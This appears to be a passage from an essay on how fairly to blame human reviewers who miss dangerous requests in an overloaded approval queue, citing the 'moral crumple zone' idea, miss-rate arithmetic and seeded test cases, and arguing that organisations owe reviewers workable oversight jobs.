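Nobody could have examined all 400 requests, so it would be unfair to blame the reviewer for not doing so. But they could have examined that particular one, and whether they deserve blame for missing it depends on how they chose which requests to skip. It would be careless at any workload to check a spelling correction carefully but skip a command that named the production database. Skipping a request that looked just like forty harmless ones before it is much easier to excuse.

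It is fair to criticize a reviewer who could safely have let the queue grow or told a manager that the job was impossible, but did neither. It is much less fair if the manager counts requests per hour and complains about delays. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. Madeleine Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash, but protect the system rather than the people.

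The organisation has less of an excuse, since it could have calculated before the shift began that 400 reviews at 90 seconds each would take ten hours. Its fault doesn't automatically clear the reviewer. After the Tempe crash, safety investigators criticised both the operator and Uber, but only the operator faced criminal charges.

One miss is also poor evidence of carelessness. A reviewer who catches 95% of dangerous requests has a 64% chance of missing at least one of 20. The fault also looks more obvious once people know which step contained it. The psychologist James Reason recommended asking whether other competent people would have acted the same way in the same circumstances. A company can test this with seeded cases, giving the same request to other reviewers with the same information and workload. If most of them approve it too, disciplining one person won't prevent the mistake from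 happening again.

If the administrator approved the deletion at ten to four without reading step seven, she would be easier to blame than the overloaded reviewer, because she had the authority to wait and skipped the step to avoid being late for a demonstration. Her employer would share the blame if it had given her nobody to hand the decision to, or had punished people for similar delays.

An organisation that holds reviewers responsible owes them a job they can do. Each shift must include enough time for careful review and for interruptions. Mitchell and colleagues also ask deployers to train people to recognise fatigue, to rotate their work and to help them keep their skills. They argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, which now falls almost entirely on users. Faas and colleagues treat poor work design as a failure of oversight in itself.

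Reviewers should also know that they will face seeded cases and how the company will use their scores. They should not get into trouble for refusing a request that turns out to have been safe.
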